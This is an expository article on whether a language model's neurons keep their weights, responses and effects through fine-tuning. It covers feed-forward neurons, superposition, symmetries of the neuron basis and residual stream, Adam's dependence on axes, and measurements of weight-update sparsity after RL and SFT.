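# Does a Language Model's Neuron Basis Stay Fixed Through Fine-Tuning?

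## Neurons, the neuron basis and three senses of staying fixed

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. During post-training, developers train the same network further until it follows instructions, declines certain requests and behaves like an assistant. The public mostly uses the post-trained version. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, have often studied the base model instead, and their findings apply to the post-trained version only if post-training leaves those parts largely unchanged. The smallest part they commonly study is the neuron. Post-training might preserve each neuron's function, or it might redistribute functions among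 the neurons.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token separately.

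Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They also showed that the output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Leaving out constant terms:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its input weights $k_i$ determine what it responds to, its activation $m_i$ is how strongly it responds to the current input, and its output weights $v_i$ are the direction it adds to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

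Geva and colleagues called $v_i$ a value vector, and later work has kept the name. In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues separated the constant part of a neuron's contribution from the part that varies with the input. If $e_w$ is the output embedding of a token $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies that token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights. One value vector in GPT-2 gives high scores to "drinks", "coffee" and "tea" whatever the text, but it substantially changes a prediction only when $m_i$ is large. This calculation covers only the direct effect on the output. Later layers also take the contribution as input and can amplify it, cancel it or transform it.

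Newer models mostly use a gated version of the layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with the SwiGLU gate. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, each neuron then has a second set of input weights, the gate $g_i$, and its activation is a product:

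$$m_i=\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(k_i\cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. The layer's output is still a sum of activations times value vectors, but an activation can now be strongly negative, which makes the neuron subtract its value vector from the stream. Checking whether a neuron's weights have changed now means comparing three vectors. Comparing only one of the two input vectors is risky, because Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and input weights are nearly at right angles.

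The $n$ activations of a layer form a vector of their own, and the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron is the neuron basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its axes special. The neuron basis qualifies because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, and they reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this sort. The residual stream has no such basis in theory: an engineer could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. (In practice its coordinates are not quite arbitrary, an effect that *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally blames on the Adam optimizer.)

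### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from prompts $x_j$ paired with good answers $y_j$. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) writes the loss as $-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)$, which falls as the model assigns more probability to these answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the product of SFT, and scores each answer by how far the new model $\pi_\theta$ has raised its probability:

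$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap affects the loss.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers combine and repeat these stages in different ways. All three objectives depend on output probabilities and contain no term for individual neurons, so training changes or preserves those neurons only as a side effect.

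### Neurons with several meanings

A single neuron can respond to several patterns. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to examine the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, and the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these patterns were closely related, but some neurons respond to things with no evident connection. Researchers call those neurons polysemantic.

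The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, in which two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h=f_1-f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present at once, which happens in one input in ten thousand if each appears independently in 1% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw small toy models learn similar arrangements during training. When features were rarely active, a two-dimensional layer stored five of them as the points of a pentagon.

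Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron axis, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features because the features no longer line up with the neuron axes, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. A researcher who finds that neurons have become harder to read after post-training therefore has to determine whether the cause is superposition, a rotation like this one, or something else.

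A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the features wherever they point. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the simple form that Chopra gives, an encoder and a decoder share one matrix $M$, which has far more rows than $x$ has coordinates:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction, and each entry of $c$ is a latent, which measures how much of the corresponding direction the input contains. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second pushes most latents to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Many published SAEs learn a separate decoder matrix and replace ReLU with a variant that has a learned threshold. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at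 once.

Researchers disagree about how much better this is than reading neurons directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that directions may carry more meaning than single neuron axes, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small gap in interpretability. Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model. Nobody has to train anything to obtain them, and neuron 1,900 of layer 8 exists in the base model and in every fine-tuned descendant that keeps its architecture.

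### Same weights, same responses, same effect

That shared index makes comparison easy, and it also makes it easy to run together three different questions about neuron $i$.

*Does it keep nearly the same weights?* Anyone with both models can check this by comparing the old and new versions of $k_i$, $g_i$ and $v_i$, for example by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The comparison doesn't require running either model on text.

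*Does it respond to the same inputs?* To test this, a researcher runs a collection of texts through both models and records $m_i$. The answer depends on the weights and on $x$, which every earlier layer affects.

*Does the neuron have the same effect on the output?* To test this, researchers must switch the neuron off or force its activation to some value, then measure how the model's predictions change. The result also depends on everything downstream of the neuron.

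Published headlines often blur the three senses of staying fixed. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) describes fine-tuning as largely replacing individual neurons, on the evidence that few of the top-ranked neurons for a task are the same in base and instruction-tuned models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, describe a tiny set of "keystone" neurons, whose removal makes the model collapse, as stable and largely in place by the end of pretraining. These findings sound opposed but could easily both be right, since a neuron can drop out of a task's top 200 without any change to its weights, and neurons that are strongly active on every task are an unusual group to generalise from.

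### A layer with three neurons

A toy layer shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, and earlier layers set the first to 1 for French text, the second for dates and the third for computer code. The layer has three ReLU neurons, one per coordinate, with input weights $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ and value vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$. The layer therefore outputs $a$ for French text, $b$ for a date and $c$ for code.

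Swapping two neurons, along with their input weights and value vectors, doesn't change what a layer computes, because the layer sums the neurons' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. But it can change the result of comparing neurons by index. If neuron 1 responds to French, neuron 2 does not, and their input weights are orthogonal, then comparing index 1 before and after the swap shows a cosine similarity of 0 between the input weights and the loss of the response to French. Both results are correct for that index but misleading about the layer, because the neuron that responds to French is now at index 2.

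If we instead rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, neuron 1 gets input weights $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and value vector $0.71(a+b)$, and neuron 2 gets $(-0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and $0.71(b-a)$. Neuron 1 now responds equally to French and to dates, and reordering the neurons can't restore the old ones. A date still produces $b$. But French text gives neuron 2 a negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the output is an equal mix of $a$ and $b$ instead of $a$ alone. Without the ReLU, the two neurons' contributions would add up to $a$.

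In the last case, fine-tuning barely changes the input weights of neuron 3, moving them from $(0,0,1)$ to $(0.02,0,1)$, a cosine similarity of 0.9998. But the earlier layers now write different values to the third coordinate. Code now produces 0.1 there, and a harmful request produces 1 instead of 0, so neuron 3 has changed from a code neuron to a harmful-request neuron. If later layers have also learned to use $c$ as a cue for refusal, the neuron has a new function with almost the same weights. Later layers could also change on their own, in which case the neuron would keep its weights and responses but affect the output differently.

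| What changes | Same weights? | Same responses? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 trade places | Not by index; yes once paired up | Not by index; yes once paired up | Not by index; yes once paired up |
| Axes 1 and 2 rotate by 45 degrees | No (cosine 0.71) | No, each input vector blends two features | No |
| Earlier layers send neuron 3 different inputs | Yes (cosine 0.9998) | No | No |
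| Only later layers change | Yes | Yes | No |

Something like the neuron 3 case happens in real models, in a much milder form. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make four models less toxic and compared the neurons before and after. The value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but activations shifted across all the feed-forward neurons, by an average ranging from 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B to 16.71% in Mistral-7B. The researchers attribute the drop in toxicity to the accumulation of these small shifts. The result shows that neurons' activity can change even when their value vectors barely do, though an average shift of that size looks more like a change in how strongly a neuron fires than a change in its function.

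### What a mismatch would cost

Interpretability tools take enough labour, data or compute to build that people want to reuse them. The annotators who worked with Geva and colleagues in 2022 needed 8.5 minutes to label each value vector by hand. At that pace, one person would need more than 5,000 hours to label the roughly 36,000 neurons of the smallest GPT-2. Probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as toxicity from a model's activations, need labelled data, and Yang and colleagues used a set of 561,808 labelled comments for theirs. Dictionaries take the most resources. According to figures that Shi and colleagues collected, training the more than 400 SAEs of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more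 than a trillion parameters.

Each tool depends on something different staying fixed. A label that describes the texts a neuron responds to is still right after post-training if the responses are the same. A label based on the neuron's value vector depends on the output weights staying the same, and switching a neuron off to change behaviour works only if doing so still has the same effect. Probes and SAEs read many neurons at once, so they depend on whole directions keeping their meaning.

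Researchers often have tools for a different checkpoint from the one they want to study. *Gemma Scope* includes transcoders trained on the pretrained 2B model, not the chat version. Transcoders are networks that imitate a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of concept detectors on 500 concepts, in which researchers applied a base-model dictionary to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B because nobody had made one for that checkpoint. The SAE latents performed worse than simpler supervised methods, and the mismatch may be part of the reason at that model size.

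## Theory: which changes of basis are possible and what training does to them

Many different settings of a transformer's weights compute the same function. If post-training moved a model from one such setting to another, neuron 1,900 could have a new role even though the model's behaviour had not changed, and comparing neurons by index would be pointless. How realistic this is depends on which changes of basis preserve the output and whether training tends to produce them.

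### Reordering and rescaling neurons

It helps to stack the weight vectors of a gated layer into matrices. The gate vectors $g_i$ form the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$, the input weights $k_i$ form the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$, and the value vectors $v_i$ form the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. The layer's output is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

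where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles coordinates. Apply $P$ to the rows of the gate and up matrices, and apply the same shuffle to the columns of the down matrix. Swish and $\odot$ act on each coordinate separately, so shuffling before them has the same effect as shuffling after them:

$$W_{\text{down}}P^{\top}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(PW_{\text{gate}}x)\odot PW_{\text{up}}x\big)=W_{\text{down}}P^{\top}P\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

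The last step holds because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves the same result for the other common gated layers, if the gate and up matrices get the same shuffle. A layer with $n$ neurons therefore has $n!$ equivalent orderings. Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so its number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

In many models, neurons can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its value vector by $c$ cancels the change. The same rescaling works in a SwiGLU layer between $k_i$ and $v_i$. It fails for the gate, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because doubling the input to Swish does not double its output. The same is true of GELU, the nonlinearity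 in GPT-2, so *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) excludes GELU layers from its list of exact rescaling symmetries.

In gated layers, $c$ can also be negative. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that a gated layer's output does not change under any reordering of its neurons combined with any set of sign flips. When two models are compared, cosine similarity ignores a positive rescaling, but a flipped neuron would score −1 on both its input weights and its value vector. All its activations would change sign, but its contribution to the residual stream would stay the same.

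### Why neurons cannot rotate for free

A rotation mixes neurons, and then the order of operations matters. Let $x=(1,-1)$ be the inputs to the nonlinearity in two ReLU neurons, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves alone. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which then rotates to a different point:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)=(1.41,\,0),\qquad R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=(0.71,\,0.71)$$

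The next matrix can't correct for this either. The original neurons turn the inputs $(0,-1.41)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ into $(0,0)$ and $(0.71,0)$. After the rotation by $R$, ReLU turns both into $(1,0)$, so no choice of output weights can give them different outputs.

The architecture privileges the neuron basis in the sense that its nonlinearity restricts which changes of basis can pass through it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified which invertible matrices $A$ can pass through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, meaning that some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Ax)=B\,\sigma(x)$ for all $x$. With no nonlinearity, any invertible $A$ qualifies. With ReLU, only permutations combined with positive rescalings do, and with a sigmoid, only permutations. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds GELU to the functions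 for which every allowed $A$ is a permutation times a diagonal matrix.

Later layers can partly adapt to a rotation if they are trained further. Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer image classifier, transformed the weights of one layer, froze everything up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random permutations with rescaling. They also measured how many directions in image models matched a concept that people can name. In a network with ReLU, more individual neurons than rotated combinations of them matched such a concept. Rotating the axes made no such difference in two networks without an activation function at the point measured. These results come from vision models, but they suggest that the nonlinearity makes single neurons easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures.

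### The residual stream can rotate

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. Between the stream and each layer, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change a vector's length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this fact to prove that an entire transformer can change axes without any change in its output. The recipe is to rotate the token embeddings by $Q$ and then transform every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it:

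$$W_{\text{read}}\to W_{\text{read}}Q^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{write}}\to Q\,W_{\text{write}}$$

Each reading matrix undoes the rotation before the nonlinearity acts, and each writing matrix reapplies it afterwards. With the numbers from the ReLU example, a neuron with input weights $(1,0)$ and input $(1,-1)$ computes a dot product of 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(1.41,0)$, whose dot product is still 1.

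All layers must share the same $Q$, because they add their outputs into one stream. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, and the result is exact only once that scale is folded into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to fold that step into the neighbouring matrices too. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested these conditions on a small, randomly initialised transformer. One shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm made very little difference, but giving each matrix its own rotation changed the predictions significantly. *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that, in a trained model with 200 million parameters, a shared rotation changed the loss of about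 3.02 nats by a tiny amount, much less than the difference between two random seeds.

If training rotated the residual stream, every neuron would keep its index, its activation on every input and its effect on the output. But its input weights and value vector would point in new directions, and after a large random rotation their cosine similarities with the originals would be close to 0. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that training had replaced every neuron. Tools that read directions in the residual stream, such as probes and many SAEs, would stop working until someone applied the same rotation to them.

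### What the optimiser adds

The architecture permits these symmetries, but whether training moves the weights along them depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Rotating the weights and the loss function together also rotates the gradient. Each step from the rotated starting point is therefore the original step rotated, and the final models differ only by that rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof.

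Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a close variant. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average $u$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $s$ of its square, then divides one by the root of the other:

$$u\leftarrow\beta_1u+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad s\leftarrow\beta_2s+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{s+\epsilon}}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old values fade from the averages, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Squaring each coordinate separately does not commute with rotation, so Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. If the first gradient is $(3,1)$, Adam's first step, with the usual correction for the averages starting at zero, changes every weight by about the same amount and so lies along $(1,1)$. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(1.41,2.83)$. Adam again steps along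 $(1,1)$, but in the original axes this direction is $(1.41,0)$, which is 45 degrees away from the first step. Gradient descent would follow $(3,1)$ in the original axes in both cases.

Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does not cause this problem, because reordering commutes with squaring and squaring removes the signs. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) prove in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* that gradient descent commutes with all rotations but Adam only with permutations. Singh (2026) extends the Adam result to signed permutations in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*.

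Singh also measured how much this matters in matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Training learns two factors $U$ and $V$ whose product $UV^{\top}$ fits the measurements. Rotating both factors by the same $Q$ does not change the product, since $(UQ)(VQ)^{\top}=UV^{\top}$, so a rotated starting point computes the same thing as the original. Singh ran twelve instances of the problem from the original starting point, from a signed permutation of it and from four dense rotations of it, which mix all the coordinates.

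The signed permutations and the dense rotations moved the starting weights equally far, by about 1.4 times the weights' own size. After training with Adam, the signed permutations had changed the fitted matrix only by rounding error, while the dense rotations had changed it by an average of 33% of its size, with a range of 28% to 40%. Gradient descent reached the same matrix every time. The dense rotations did not make Adam systematically better or worse at recovering the hidden matrix. The model in this experiment is linear and tiny, so the 33% shouldn't be read as an estimate for language models. But Singh found the same effect inside the attention heads of a small transformer, where two copies that differed only by a rotation diverged at Adam's first step.

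| Change of axes | Preserves the output? | Commutes with gradient descent? | Commutes with Adam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flip the sign of a gated neuron's $k_i$ and $v_i$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale $k_i$ up and $v_i$ down | Yes for ReLU and SwiGLU, no for GELU | No | No |
| Rotate neurons | No | Not a symmetry of the model | Not a symmetry of the model |
| Rotate the residual stream | Yes, after folding in the learned scales | Yes | No |

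Rescaling fails even for gradient descent because it scales the gradients on a neuron's input weights and value vector in opposite directions, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows. With $c=2$, the gradient on the input weights halves and the gradient on the value vector doubles, although the rescaled neuron computes the same function as the original.

### Adam and the axes of the residual stream

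Researchers first noticed Adam's preference for particular axes as an unexplained pattern in the residual stream, where a few coordinates carry very large values. The 2023 study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. It uses kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values dominate. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3. Removing LayerNorm's dependence on the axes did not eliminate the effect, and several experiments made rounding error an unlikely cause, so Adam was the main remaining candidate.

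Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested the suspicion that Adam causes a privileged basis in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, though the gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This shows that Adam is the cause, at least in a model of this size.

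Adam also benefits from the standard axes. Maes and colleagues found that randomly rotating the coordinates slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model and by 96% for an image transformer. The standard axes are not the best possible ones, though, because a rotation computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than usual. Rotating the data can also change what Adam learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated a two-dimensional classification problem by less than six degrees, and Adam learned a straight boundary instead of a curved one.

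The neuron basis and the residual stream's axes are therefore special for different reasons. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron whichever optimiser is used, whereas the stream's axes are special because of Adam. This difference may start to matter in practice, because Gong and colleagues note that developers of frontier models have begun to try matrix-based optimisers, and Singh shows that one of these, Muon, commutes with rotations. But developers often still use Adam-style updates for the embeddings, so the stream's axes may remain somewhat special even in those models.

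### Why fine-tuning should leave neurons where they are

Permuting a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's loss. The argument against fine-tuning producing a permutation is that the weights would have to move a long way, and the permutation itself wouldn't lower the loss.

The order of a model's neurons comes from its random initialisation, so we shouldn't expect two models trained from different seeds to share it. Godfrey and colleagues found that reordering and rescaling the neurons isn't enough to turn one such network into another. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it doesn't randomise the order again.

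To swap two neurons, training would have to move each one's weights to the other's starting values. If their input weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, each must move 1.41 times its own length. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between value vectors before and after DPO. If the vectors' lengths stayed the same, they moved 0.14 times their length, a tenth of that distance. Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so $T$ steps can move it by about $\eta T$ only if they all go in the same direction. Fine-tuning usually combines a low learning rate with far fewer steps than pretraining.

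The direct route to a swap also passes through worse models. In the earlier toy example, one neuron has input weights $(1,0,0)$ and value vector $a$ for French, and the other has $(0,1,0)$ and $b$ for dates. Halfway through a swap, both have input weights $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and value vector $0.5(a+b)$, so the layer produces the same output, $0.5(a+b)$, for French text and for dates. Training would have to raise the loss and then bring it back down, ending no lower than it started.

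Some paths avoid this barrier. If a layer has an idle neuron whose value vector is zero, that neuron's input weights can change without affecting the output. If they came to match those of the French neuron, the value vector $a$ could move gradually from the French neuron to the idle one, also without changing the output. But the loss is flat along such a path, so the gradient does not push the weights along it. Any such move would come from noise or side effects of the optimiser.

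Rotations of the residual stream are harder to rule out, because a rotation can grow smoothly from zero without crossing a loss barrier. The gradient on every batch is orthogonal to this motion, so gradient descent has no first-order tendency to rotate the stream. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so its steps can include some rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from models no larger than Pythia-70m, that transformers trained from different seeds differ by a rotation of the residual stream, as do checkpoints within a single training run. If that were true of fine-tuning, neurons would keep their responses while their weights appeared to change completely. The cosine similarity of 0.99 after DPO is evidence against a large rotation in that case, since such a rotation would have turned all the value vectors.

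Singh's experiments with attention heads give more direct evidence. The query and key matrices of a head can rotate together without changing the model's output, so training could drift here too. Singh rotated the heads of the public GPT-2-small, then fine-tuned the rotated and unrotated copies on the same Shakespeare text for 500 steps. Averaging the two copies' weights without first aligning them raised the loss by 0.85 to 1.19 nats, which means that fine-tuning had not returned them to the same axes. After Singh aligned the heads with a best-fit rotation, averaging did not raise the loss.

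The timing of the split also mattered. Singh trained a small text model, made a rotated copy and then trained both versions for another 1,500 steps. When the copies split at the very start, averaging them after alignment raised the loss by 0.035 to 0.048 nats. When they split after 100 steps of shared training, the increase was 0.002 to 0.003 nats, and after 300 steps there was none. Copies fine-tuned from a pretrained model share far more training than this. The two copies in the 300-step case may still not have learned the same thing, since the products of their query and key matrices differed by 28%.

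### New roles without a change of basis

The small-step argument covers only changes that don't reduce the new training loss. If a neuron would reduce that loss by responding to something else, the loss can fall at every step of the change, and the theory of symmetries doesn't rule the change out.

Such a change may not need to be large. For example, code might put 1 on one coordinate of a layer's input, and a harmful request might put 10 on another. A ReLU neuron with weights $(1,0)$ on these two coordinates then outputs 1 for code and 0 for the request. If its weights change to $(1,0.14)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the old ones, it still outputs 1 for code but outputs 1.4 for the request. The neuron now responds most strongly to a different kind of text, without any permutation or rotation. Changes in other layers can have the same result, as they did for the toy code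 neuron.

The argument is also weaker for long post-training runs with high learning rates, where the weights could move much farther than in a brief round of DPO. Permutation and reassignment leave different traces in the weights. After a permutation, a matching algorithm can find a neuron very close to the old one at another index. If training has instead changed the neuron's function, the old version may no longer exist anywhere in the layer.

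## Weight changes: how many parameters move in post-training, and how far

The argument that fine-tuning leaves neurons in place assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Anyone with the weights from before and after a training stage can check this by subtracting one set from the other. Researchers mostly report update sparsity, the share of weights whose stored value has not changed, and the size of the whole change relative to the weights. Update sparsity has received most of the attention, but the relative size of the change is more informative about neurons.

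### Most stored weights stay the same after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, covering ten models and seven algorithms and counting DPO and similar preference methods as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL straight from its base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged. SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

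Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, apart from the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, and the update matrices in the four models measured had more than 99% of the highest possible rank.

The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights would reproduce the original run. They restarted training from the same point, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed in the original run. With DPO, 94% of the weights ended up within 0.00001 of their values in the original run. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, 90.5% did. In both cases, every weight was within 0.0001. The PRIME model trained this way scored 72.2% on a set of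 competition maths problems, against 69.8% for the original run.

The headline range depends partly on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which hides real changes in very small weights. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% in one model and from 81% to 52% in another, though it barely changed in several others. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a relative tolerance on a mostly newer set of models and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. RL still changes fewer weights than SFT by this measure, but its updates look less sparse than in Mukherjee and colleagues' results.

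The figures remain uncertain even after this recount. Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% sparsity for DeepScaleR, a small maths model trained with RL, while Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, report 77.4% for what appears to be the same checkpoint. The figures probably differ because DeepScaleR's developers stored it in a 32-bit format, and Yu and colleagues rounded both the base and trained models to 16 bits before comparing them. If rounding can change the figure that much, it may also explain much of the sparsity.

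### What rounding hides

Language models mostly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fractional part. That allows 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, derive a rule of thumb: the stored value of a weight $w$ changes only if

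$$|\Delta w|\gtrsim\frac{|w|}{256}$$

A weight of 0.02 must therefore move by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of one millionth this takes about 80 steps in the same direction. The exact number depends on where the weight starts between two rounding boundaries, and from the midpoint it would be about 60. A weight of 0.0002 could change after a single step.

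Most training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, updates that copy and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model runs. Small updates add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. Some setups update the bfloat16 weights directly, so small updates are lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such setups need larger learning rates to compensate.

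In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how the number format affects the share of weights that change from one update to the next, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the middle of RL. More than 99% of the 32-bit master weights changed. After rounding, the share was 2.4% in the 16-bit format FP16, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. FP16 has a finer fractional part than bfloat16.

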